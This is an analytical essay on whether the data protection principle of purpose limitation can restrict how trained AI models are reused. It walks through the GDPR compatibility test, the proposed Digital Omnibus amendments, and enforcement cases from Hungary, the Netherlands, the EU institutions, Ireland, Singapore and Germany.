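# Can purpose limitation constrain how powerful AI models are redeployed?

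## What purpose limitation is and how AI models come to be reused

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data (information about an identifiable person) for a stated purpose may not then use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. A clinic that records a diagnosis to treat a patient cannot simply hand the record to the patient's employer. The rule dates back to the 1970s and is now part of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

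Some scholars want to apply purpose limitation to AI. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that anyone who holds a trained model should use it and pass it on only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. Others try to reach a similar result through licences, contracts or technical locks. How well any of this can work for a powerful model depends partly on how the original rule operates and partly on how models come to be reused.

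### The two halves of the rule

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), a detailed official reading of the rule, divides it into purpose specification and compatible use. The Working Party was then the EU's independent advisory body on data protection.

Purpose specification is the duty to state a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose before collecting data. It falls on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. In the Working Party's reading, a purpose is specific when it is defined tightly enough to show which processing it covers, explicit when the controller expresses it clearly, and legitimate when it respects the law in general, including the law against discrimination. Without a purpose, nobody can work out which data are relevant or how long the controller may keep them.

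The compatible use requirement allows data to be reused for a new purpose if that purpose is close enough to the original one, which is judged case by case. The Article 29 Working Party defended this flexibility by arguing that data may turn out to be useful for something nobody had in mind when it was collected. It also cautioned that the purpose a controller announces may differ from the one it pursues, in which case the actual purpose counts. Compatible use depends on purpose specification, since a later use can only be incompatible with a purpose that someone has specified.

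### Where the rule came from

Officials arrived at purpose limitation when governments and companies began to move their files from paper onto computers. An early statement of it is *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by the US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses. By its own account, most of its members had probably felt no urgency at the outset, but they became convinced that computers were making it easier for record systems to affect people and leaving people with less say over the records. One of the committee's five principles was that people must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The committee wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies to back this principle.

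In the same year the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, adopted a similar resolution on data banks in the private sector. Its 1974 resolution on the public sector was more lenient. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a public body could use data for new purposes if a law explicitly permitted it, if a competent authority granted an exception, or if the data bank's rules were amended. How much protection remains under the third condition depends on who can amend the rules.

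The rule took roughly its present form in 1980, in privacy guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. Under the current version (OECD, 2013), an organisation should specify its purposes by the time it collects personal data, and again whenever those purposes change. It needs the person's consent or legal authority to use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108, followed in 1981, and an EU directive in 1995. Three decades after the guidelines were issued, experts advising the OECD reviewed them, judged the balance of the original principles generally sound, and kept those principles.

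These texts guard against function creep, the gradual spread of a system or dataset to uses beyond its original purposes. The American government, for example, created the Social Security number to keep track of workers' earnings for their pensions. By 1973, as the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems observed, the number was drifting towards an all-purpose personal identifier, and the public worried that someone would use it to assemble dossiers from scattered records. This drift could happen without any single step looking like a decision to give every American an identity number.

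In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". People who use the term are objecting that what others present as more of the same is really a change in kind, and that it needs a debate that has not yet happened.

### Why a model is cheap to reuse

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, each of which is the strength of a connection between simple processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

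The first and largest stage of training a model's weights takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a file, and copying it takes only some storage and bandwidth. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which the first owner still has.

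Adapting a model is also cheap compared with building one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. For example, a developer might take a general-purpose model and train it further on a large collection of radiology images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported fine-tuning cost of about $10,000 for one large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, excluding the cost of the original training.

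*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. It concludes that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals, but less so about governments and large companies, which can buy or rent the hardware.

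How a model can be reused depends largely on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests and receive answers over a network without getting access to the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, still without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and code. A developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

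### Four routes to redeployment

Redeployment means giving an existing model a different use, user or setting from the one for which its developer built, released or sold it. The simplest way to redeploy a model is for the developer to change its own rules. A company that hosts a model usually has a use policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. The company can revise the policy to allow a use it once forbade, without changing the model or moving any files. If the change is made in a private contract with a single customer, outsiders may never learn of it.

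A customer can also use existing access for a new purpose. A shop that drafts replies to complaints with a model can use the same interface to rank the people complaining by how likely they are to sue. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use and refuse service. But Tse and colleagues describe hosts as having a narrow view of what customers do downstream. Customers often build their own products on a hosted model, and the developer then sees the text going in and out but not the decisions people make based on it.

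When a model's weights are available, recipients can adapt them, and this happens on a very large scale. Chinese open-weight models alone had passed 10 billion downloads by November 2026, according to ministry figures in People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The article describes Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages that developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a model for designing and inspecting display panels that the manufacturer BOE built on a Chinese open-weight model. Both are redeployments of the kind the original developers hoped for when they published the weights.

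Harmful adaptation works in the same way. A recipient can fine-tune away a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy on, and Tse and colleagues note that the original developer can no longer observe the use or trace an abuse to its source. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it. Theft would produce the same situation without the developer's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

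Finally, a holder may sell or pass on the model or access to it. This case worries Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, who imagine a medical model for detecting depression ending up with insurers or recruiters. Governments have begun to take an interest in such transfers, mostly because of national rivalry. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) report that China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. They also report that the US Department of Homeland Security has issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Both measures concern who supplies a model to whom, and neither limits what the recipient does with it. Brand and Lambert add that it is unclear how the American order applies to models that someone else has fine-tuned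 from DeepSeek's.

A model can also go through several of these routes in turn. A firm might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for medical notes and sell hosted access to the result. One of its customers might then use the service to assess insurance claims. The original developer has no contract with that customer and probably doesn't know the customer exists.

### Four questions to ask of any constraint

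A statute, a licence, a contract and a lock on a chip are very different things, but the same four questions show how much each can do to hold a model to its purpose:

1. Is the purpose defined, closely enough to tell a use inside it from a use outside it?
2. Can anyone see a breach?
3. Can someone punish the breach?
4. Can the party that the purpose binds rewrite it?

Data protection law has at least a formal answer to each. The controller must specify a purpose, and can adopt a new one only if it is compatible with the old one or rests on consent or law. The OECD guidelines give people a right to learn what data an organisation holds about them, and call for openness about the main purposes for which data is used. They also recommend that governments provide sanctions and set up enforcement authorities with adequate resources and technical expertise.

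The Social Security number shows why the fourth question matters too. Part of the number's spread was legal. A 1972 Act required numbers for everyone who benefited from a federally supported programme, and the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems could only recommend that officials read it narrowly. If a body has the power to widen a purpose and benefits from doing so, there may be no breach to detect or punish.

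For AI models, however, it can be hard even to identify the purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts two kinds of model. The builder of a task-specific model starts from a task, such as predicting which borrowers will default, and expresses it in training data that pairs inputs with the right answers. A regulator can largely infer the model's purpose from that data. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and go into many different products, and its builder starts without any particular task in mind.

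*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which discusses general-purpose models trained on recordings of brain activity, says that many later uses are unknown when the data are collected, and "arguably unknowable". A developer could write down "to assist users with a wide range of tasks" as the purpose, but this is so broad that hardly any later use could be incompatible with it.

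Critics of purpose limitation made a similar complaint about data well before the current generation of models. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote several of them, including Moerel and Prins, who argued that the principle must be abandoned because modern analysis depends on reusing data for purposes nobody specified in advance. Biega and Finck disagree. They cite experiments in which search and recommendation systems gained less and less from additional data, and they conclude that the principle remains workable and useful, though badly enforced. Their reply is persuasive for the systems they studied, which profile people, personalise services or make decisions. It applies only partly to general-purpose models, which, unlike those systems, have no specific job that someone can name.

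There seem to be two ways around the problem. One is to wait until the model is built into a product and attach the purpose to that product. A hospital that builds a tool for sorting emergency patients has a purpose in mind, even if the underlying model has none, and anyone can ask whether a later use of the tool fits that purpose. But the model itself can still be used in other products. The other way is to define the purpose negatively, by listing forbidden uses. Such a list can be passed on with the model and is fairly easy to write, but it reverses the burden in the original rule. Under that rule, a controller who wants to do something new with personal data has to show that the new use is compatible, or find consent or a law to support it, whereas a list of prohibitions allows any use that its drafters did not think to include.

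## How data protection law judges a change of purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires purpose specification and compatible use. Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider when judging whether a new use of personal data is compatible. The controller can skip that judgement if the new use is based on consent or a suitable law.

### How specific a purpose has to be

The Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion gives examples of purposes that are usually too vague unless the controller adds detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". Customers cannot tell from these phrases what the company will do with their data. The detail needed depends on the setting. A retailer that analyses purchases across Europe to personalise its offers has more to explain than a small shop with a list of local customers.

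By this standard, "developing AI" is probably too vague as well, since it covers both a spam filter and a tool for choosing which staff to dismiss. But a vague purpose doesn't give the controller more freedom, because the Working Party would reconstruct an unclear purpose from the facts, including what people could reasonably expect when they provided their data.

### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider five factors:

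1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it includes sensitive categories such as health, or criminal convictions;
4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).

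The list is open-ended and the factors have no fixed weights. The controller makes the assessment itself, normally without asking anyone's permission, and must be able to justify the result later. The Working Party expected many cases to be easy. A retailer that delivers a weekly vegetable box can obviously reuse the customer's address for each delivery. The retailer needs to think harder before using the customer's purchase history to send offers for other products.

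The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the test in 2022 in *Digi* (case C-77/21). After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests. It left the copy in place for about eighteen months, until an ethical hacker accessed it and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi, and the company's challenge reached the Court.

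The Court treated the copying as further processing that had to pass the test. It explained that the five factors reflect the need for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and that they keep later uses within customers' legitimate expectations. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. Errors in the customer database could disrupt the service customers were paying for, so the Court saw a link between the contracts and the tests. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. The Court also held, under a separate rule about storage, that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs required.

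The *Digi* judgment is helpful on routine maintenance, but it gives less guidance on bigger changes of purpose, because fixing a database is closely related to running the service that depends on it.

### One set of transcripts, two models

Suppose a telephone company tells customers that it keeps transcripts of support chats to resolve their problems and check the quality of its service. It now wants to use the transcripts to train a model that drafts replies for its support staff. A year later, it wants to use them to train a second model, which predicts which customers will miss payments if they buy a handset in instalments.

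The link is fairly close for the first model, because drafting better replies is part of running the support service. Predicting whether someone will pay is a different activity, connected to support only in that the same company does both.

As for context, customers write to support because something is broken, and they often have to explain their circumstances to get help. Most would expect the company to learn from its past chats, though some would be surprised that it does so by training a model. A customer who once asked for an extra week to pay because she had lost her job would be far more surprised if that remark counted against her when she next wanted a phone.

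The data poses a difficulty for both models because the transcripts are free text, and customers mention illnesses, disabilities and divorces unprompted. The support model doesn't need these details, so the company can try to remove them before training. But they may be among the most useful predictors for the credit model, which would give the company a reason to keep them. Even if the purposes are compatible, processing health data also requires a separate exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

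The support model is likely to do little harm. It might give a clumsy reply or, at worst, reveal a fragment of one customer's chat to another. The credit model can lead to someone being refused a contract. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only on limited grounds.

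Safeguards also strengthen the case for the support model more than the case for the credit model. The company can replace names with codes, restrict access to the training data and let customers opt out. It could do the same when training the credit model, but it would still need to match each transcript to a payment record, and the model's score would still be attached to a named applicant.

So the support model probably passes, but the credit model almost certainly fails. The Working Party made a similar distinction for large-scale data analysis in general. If an organisation is looking for trends and doesn't use the results to make decisions about individuals, the new use may well be compatible. If it wants to predict how particular people will behave and to act on those predictions, it will almost always need their consent.

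The first conclusion is less certain than the second. If the company sent the transcripts to an outside developer, which used them to improve a model for all its clients, the new purpose would be less closely linked to the original one, and customers would have less reason to expect it. Even when a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the company must tell customers about the new purpose before that use starts.

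The test applies to the transcripts, not directly to what the company makes from them. Suppose the company adapts its finished support model to credit scoring without going back to the transcripts. Whether this counts as a further use of the transcripts depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

### Ways round the test

A controller that fails the test, or prefers not to take it, can ask for consent. The telephone company could ask its customers whether it may use their old chats for credit scoring. Consent has to be specific, informed and freely given, and people can withdraw it. Few customers would have much reason to agree, and those who did would probably be the ones with nothing embarrassing in their chats, so the data would be less useful for predicting default.

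Second, a law can permit the new use. It must be a necessary and proportionate means to one of the public aims listed in Article 23, such as national security, tax collection or the enforcement of civil claims. The Court of Justice considered an example in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023). Swedish tax law required a building company to keep a register of who was on site. A client disputing the bill asked a Swedish court to order the firm that kept the register for the company to hand it over as evidence of the hours worked. The Court of Justice accepted that a national law could allow this change of purpose, but the judge would have to weigh the workers' interests before ordering disclosure.

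Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest is "not considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose, provided the controller applies safeguards such as pseudonymisation. A recital to the GDPR (an explanatory passage before the articles) rules out using statistical results to support decisions about particular people. A company therefore can't use the statistics exception for a model that informs individual credit decisions, even though fitting a model to past data is a statistical exercise. The meaning of "research" is less settled, and lawmakers are now debating it.

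### Police data

Directive 2016/680, rather than the GDPR, applies when police and prosecutors process data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Article 4(2) allows them to reuse data for another of these purposes if EU or national law authorises the controller to process the data for the new purpose, and the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. They don't have to show that the new purpose is close to the original one or that anyone expected the new use. Most of the protection therefore depends on how narrowly legislators draft the authorising law.

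The Court of Justice has at least insisted that police and prosecutors not treat a new purpose as if it were the original one. In a Bulgarian case decided in 2022 (C-180/21), prosecutors gathered a man's data while investigating an offence in which he appeared to be a victim, and later used it to prosecute him. The Court held that investigation and prosecution were different purposes, so the prosecutors had to meet both conditions.

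Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies a stricter test to data from covert surveillance. In its 2016 judgment on the powers of the federal criminal police, it asked whether the constitution would allow an authority to collect the same data again for the new purpose by similarly intrusive means. Lawyers call this test hypothetical new collection. If police may tap a phone only to prevent something as serious as a terrorist attack, they cannot pass the recordings to colleagues investigating benefit fraud, because those colleagues could not have obtained a phone tap for their investigation.

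Under the court's test, the new purpose must be about as weighty as one that would justify the surveillance, but the police need only a specific lead for further investigation, not evidence of a danger as concrete as the one that originally justified it. The court did not relax the evidence requirement for data from bugged homes or covert computer searches. If the same authority uses the data for the same task, to protect the same interests, the court does not regard this as a change of purpose.

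This approach has an advantage over the GDPR's five factors because it depends on how intrusively the state obtained the data, which is a matter of record, and requires no judgement about how similar two purposes are. It would be hard to apply to companies, though, because they get most of their data from customers who hand it over, so there is no comparable threshold for testing a new use.

### Can the rule survive data-driven business?

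The compatibility test nearly had a much larger exception. In 2012 the European Commission proposed letting controllers process data even for incompatible purposes if they had a legal ground other than their own legitimate interests. The Working Party objected in its opinion that this would leave the rule with little force. In 2015 the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the exception to legitimate interests as well. The final GDPR included neither version.

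Critics thought the law restricted reuse too much. Biega and Finck quote Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, who argued that big data can reach its potential only if organisations reuse data "for different purposes over and over again". Voss and Padova thought innovation depended on processing data "without a pre-determined purpose". In the critics' view, the value of a dataset often becomes clear only after someone has analysed it, so a rule that requires the purpose first will prevent discoveries. Biega and Finck agree that reuse can be valuable, and give the example of developers using recordings from voice-operated devices to train algorithms that predict a user's health. But the example also shows why people want the rule, because someone who asks a device for the weather forecast has not asked for a diagnosis.

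In reply to the critics, Biega and Finck cite the diminishing returns from extra data and simulations in which researchers randomly shuffled search queries or product ratings in users' profiles and still personalised results well. This is good evidence against the claim that companies must keep everything, but it bears more directly on data minimisation, the related rule that controllers should use no more data than they need. Even if the telephone company needed only a few thousand transcripts for its credit model, that purpose would be just as unexpected to the customers who wrote them.

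Biega and Finck also argue that purpose limitation helps maintain a balance of power between people and the organisations that hold their data. A person who hands over data knows little about what it might later reveal, and a controller free to choose its purpose afterwards would have no definite obligations to that person. This seems to me the better argument for purpose limitation in particular, although it rests on a value rather than an experiment. Biega and Finck admit that the rule is hard to apply, because developers lack concrete guidance, using less data can affect some groups more than others, and removing someone's data from a trained model takes substantial resources.

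The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Article 6(4) already lets controllers adopt purposes they did not foresee, as long as these are close enough to the original ones. The two sides still disagree about whether a company should need consent or legislation before adopting a more distant purpose.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would narrow the definition of personal data, let companies rely on their legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems, and make it easier to reuse data for research.

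The Commission proposed that further processing for research should count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". This mostly confirms the existing presumption. The new definition of scientific research matters more, because it covers work that supports innovation and may also further a commercial interest. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the two changes together would let large-scale commercial work, including AI development, use exceptions meant for research in the public interest.

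The Council of the EU kept the presumption but tightened the definition of research. Its June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires research to be autonomous and independent, follow a systematic method and produce verifiable and transparent results. An explanatory passage in an earlier Council draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that a controller cannot make something research just by declaring it so. An industrial laboratory that publishes its findings might well qualify, but a product team building a credit model to its employer's specification would struggle to.

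The clause on AI training has been less settled. The Commission put it in a new Article 88c, and in April 2026 the Council's presidency proposed to delete it. According to the presidency's explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the clause added no legal certainty because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interests. Several governments also disliked having a rule about one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral. By October the clause had returned as Article 88bis.

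Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the restored clause as putting into law what many developers already do. Companies would not need consent, but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. In *AI* (2026), from the privacy group noyb, Max Schrems by contrast calls the clause "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and predicts that AI companies' profits would typically outweigh privacy. The Council's version does look weaker than the Commission's on the right to object. The Commission wanted that right to be unconditional, while the Council relies on the GDPR's existing right, which generally requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation.

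The clause may still leave the compatibility test in place. A legitimate interest is a legal ground for processing, and purpose limitation is a separate requirement. The explanatory text accompanying the Commission's proposal said that companies relying on legitimate interests must still respect the GDPR's other principles. On that reading, the telephone company would have a firmer legal ground for training its credit model but would still have to explain how credit scoring is compatible with customer support. noyb expects that companies will be able to use data collected over decades with almost no limits. If regulators or courts adopted its reading, little of the test would remain for AI.

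Even some critics of purpose limitation are unhappy with the Commission's approach. Moerel, who with Prins had called for abandoning the principle, has argued that the original AI proposals "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The Council also dropped the Commission's new definition of personal data, but Cornelißen notes that part of the idea has returned in a new article on pseudonymisation. If a company passes on coded data and the recipient cannot identify the people behind the codes, the data would not count as personal data for the recipient. The recipient could then use it for a new purpose without applying the compatibility test. If the recipient passed the data to someone who could identify those people, the GDPR would apply again. The GDPR would still cover firms that process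 data only on another company's behalf.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. (noyb says that Germany supported the AI clause, which is possible even though it opposed the package as a whole.) Parliament and the member states can start negotiating only when Parliament has settled its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The existing test continues to apply until the institutions agree on a text.

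## How the rule has been enforced against function creep

Regulators have punished or corrected organisations whose data came to be used for new purposes, but they have seldom relied on purpose limitation alone. In some of the best-known cases, the finding that stood concerned something else, such as how long the organisation kept the data or whether it had a legal ground for using it. Governments, unlike companies, can also ask the legislature to change a purpose that restricts them.

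### Companies and agencies corrected by a regulator

The purpose limitation finding in the *Digi* case did not survive in court. In May 2020 the Hungarian authority fined the company HUF 100 million (about €260,000), the authority's largest fine at the time, for breaching both purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. Halász describes what followed in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. After the Court of Justice sent the case back to Budapest, the Metropolitan Court ruled in March 2023 that the tests were compatible with Digi's original purpose, and annulled the purpose limitation finding. Digi was still at fault for keeping the copy, which it admitted it had negligently failed to delete and then forgotten. In June the authority imposed a new fine of HUF 80 million for the overlong storage and for poor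 security, including a vulnerability that had been known for nine years.

Losing the purpose limitation finding therefore reduced the authority's fine by only a fifth. The Metropolitan Court's reasoning could matter more than the reduction. According to Halász, the court thought that satisfying even one of the GDPR's five compatibility factors might be enough to make a new purpose compatible. A controller can nearly always point to one factor in its favour, such as having encrypted the data. The court's view is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's insistence on a close link between the original purpose and the new one.

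The Dutch tax authority's fraud blacklist was a much clearer case of function creep. From November 2013 to February 2020, the authority's staff recorded proven and suspected fraud in an application called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, or fraud signalling facility). They consulted it when assessing tax returns and benefit claims. They also used it to log requests for information from other public bodies, to build risk models, and to decide whether to fine people who owed money. The Dutch data protection authority's fining decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022), counts more than 540,000 entries about over 270,000 people, including hundreds of children. The tax authority also shared some of the data with other public bodies and private parties.

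The tax authority switched the list off before the regulator finished its investigation, and the finance minister later admitted the violations. The regulator imposed fines totalling €3.7 million in April 2022, more than eight years after the list began. *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022), a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, breaks the total into six fines. The largest, €1 million, was for having no legal basis. The fine for violating purpose limitation was €750,000, the top of the normal range under the regulator's fining rules.

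The regulator punished the tax authority for failing to specify its original purpose precisely enough, so it didn't have to show that any particular use was incompatible with that purpose. The vagueness also weakened the tax authority's claim to a legal basis, since nobody could show that collecting so much data was proportionate to an unclear aim. By early 2022 the tax authority had written to about 200,000 of the people on the list, but it had told only about half of them why they were on it, and in some cases it no longer knew the reason.

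The fine came too late to stop any of this, and one part of the Dutch state paid it to another. A case about the European Commission's office software suggests that ordering an organisation to change how it works can achieve more than a fine.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021. Microsoft 365 is a cloud package for email, documents and meetings, so it handles a lot of information about staff and the people they deal with. The Commission is the controller of that data, and Microsoft is supposed to process it only on the Commission's instructions.

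After an investigation of almost three years, the EDPS found that the European Commission's contract with Microsoft did not adequately specify which types of data Microsoft could collect for which purposes (*European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*, 2024). The Commission had also failed to ensure that Microsoft acted only on documented instructions, and had not assessed whether further uses of the data were compatible with the original ones. In its purpose limitation findings, the EDPS faulted the Commission for a contract so loose that the Commission would have struggled to recognise an improper use, but did not accuse Microsoft of any particular one.

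The EDPS can fine an EU institution only for disobeying an order, so it first reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to fix the violations. It also told the Commission to suspend some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, as heise online's *Microsoft 365* reported, but the Commission meanwhile began complying and submitted its report three days before the deadline.

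In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, Wiewiórowski (2025) lists the changes that persuaded him, as head of the EDPS, to close the case in July 2025. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had given binding instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors. It had also taken steps to keep those purposes specified if Microsoft changed how the services worked, which is important because a cloud software supplier can introduce a new use of the data in a routine update. Microsoft may still process the data for other purposes where certain laws require it.

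The Commission's Microsoft 365 case probably produced the best result for purpose limitation on record, though it took four years and covered only the provisions the EDPS had examined. According to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), the Commission also made the improved terms available to other EU institutions that buy Microsoft 365 under the same agreement. A small business seeking similar terms would have much less bargaining power and no regulator's order to show Microsoft.

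The largest fine that might look like a purpose limitation case is the €310 million that Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed on LinkedIn in October 2024. People join LinkedIn to find work and make professional contacts, and the company analysed their data to target advertisements at them. It would be natural to object that advertising was a different purpose. But the regulator never examined Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company* sets out three fines:

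- €105 million for using data from outside partners without valid consent;
- €110 million for relying wrongly on contracts and legitimate interests to use other data;
- €95 million for failing to explain its legal grounds properly to users.

Purpose still played some part, because the regulator found that the consent LinkedIn had obtained was not specific enough. Framing the case around legal grounds was also practical, because a regulator that finds no legal ground for a use does not have to compare that use with the purpose for which the company collected the data.

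Even so, the decision came six years after the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net complained on behalf of 8,540 users in 2018. LinkedIn then appealed. Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision* reports on a 2026 judgment that settled how the appeal should proceed, but not whether the fines should stand. The judgment requires LinkedIn to challenge the fines and the findings of infringement under separate provisions.

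Regulators often have several grounds to choose from, so it is hard to measure how often purpose limitation leads to a fine. The best-known public tally, the GDPR Enforcement Tracker kept by the law firm CMS, groups breaches of purpose limitation with those of the other general principles, such as accuracy and storage limitation. The Digi, Dutch and LinkedIn fines come to about €314 million, counting Digi's second fine rather than its first. Only €750,000 of that, about a quarter of one per cent, was for purpose limitation. Three prominent cases can't show how common this is, and the LinkedIn fine makes up nearly all of the total, but they do show that a big fine for misusing data may have little to do with purpose limitation.

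### Governments that can change the purpose

Singapore launched TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. A phone app or a small token exchanged Bluetooth signals with others nearby. According to a later report by the news site Vulcan Post, the minister in charge promised in June 2020 that the data would be used "purely for contact tracing. Period."

Singapore's promise to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing had no legal force against the police. In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, replied for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) already let them obtain any data, including TraceTogether data. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), the minister who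 had made the promise, explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

Balakrishnan also defended the system's privacy safeguards. It recorded no locations, stored encrypted data on the user's device, and deleted the data after 25 days. The government had also published the code. These measures would have made it difficult for an agency to monitor people in secret, but they gave little protection against a police officer with the power to make someone hand over the phone.

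The government responded to the public anger with a new law in February 2021. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that public agencies could use the data only for contact tracing, except that police could also use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The restrictions overrode any other law, and agencies had to delete the data when the pandemic ended.

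The new law abandoned the original promise, but it protected people better than they had been protected while they believed that promise. Police use seems to have remained rare. In *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, Shanmugam (2022) stated that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. Shanmugam was the minister responsible for the police, but a false answer to Parliament would have been a serious risk for him. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that officials had dismantled the system, but that the police would keep the data from the murder case indefinitely in case someone challenged the conviction.

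Germany's law appeared strict from the start. Restaurants and bars used an app called Luca to record their visitors for contact tracing, and the Infection Protection Act prohibited any other use of such data. In November 2021 a man suffered severe head injuries outside a bar in Mainz and later died. Police and prosecutors looking for witnesses asked the local health office for the bar's visitor records, and it gave them the details of 21 people.

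The public learned of this from press reports in January 2022. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), Luca's operator often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. The police got around this by going through the health office, which had a legitimate reason to ask for visitor data. The app's encryption worked the same way whether the health office was tracing an infection or helping the police.

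The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings, and his press release, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), records that the authorities involved had conceded they had no right to use the data. But two months later, in Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022), the state's justice minister reported that the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, had found the access lawful. The minister would give the office's reasons only in a confidential session.

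The same office also reviewed cases in which investigators had used visitors' details written on paper. It approved three of them, two involving attempted manslaughter and one involving gang theft, after weighing the seriousness of the crime against the visitors' privacy. It objected only when police had used a contact form to identify a man accused of making a sexual insult to a waitress. The office was in effect applying a balancing test, although the commissioner read the Act as ruling one out. The minister noted that the federal parliament could amend the Act if it wanted a different result. The issue had little practical importance by then, because the state had cancelled its Luca contract and the power to require visitor records had lapsed.

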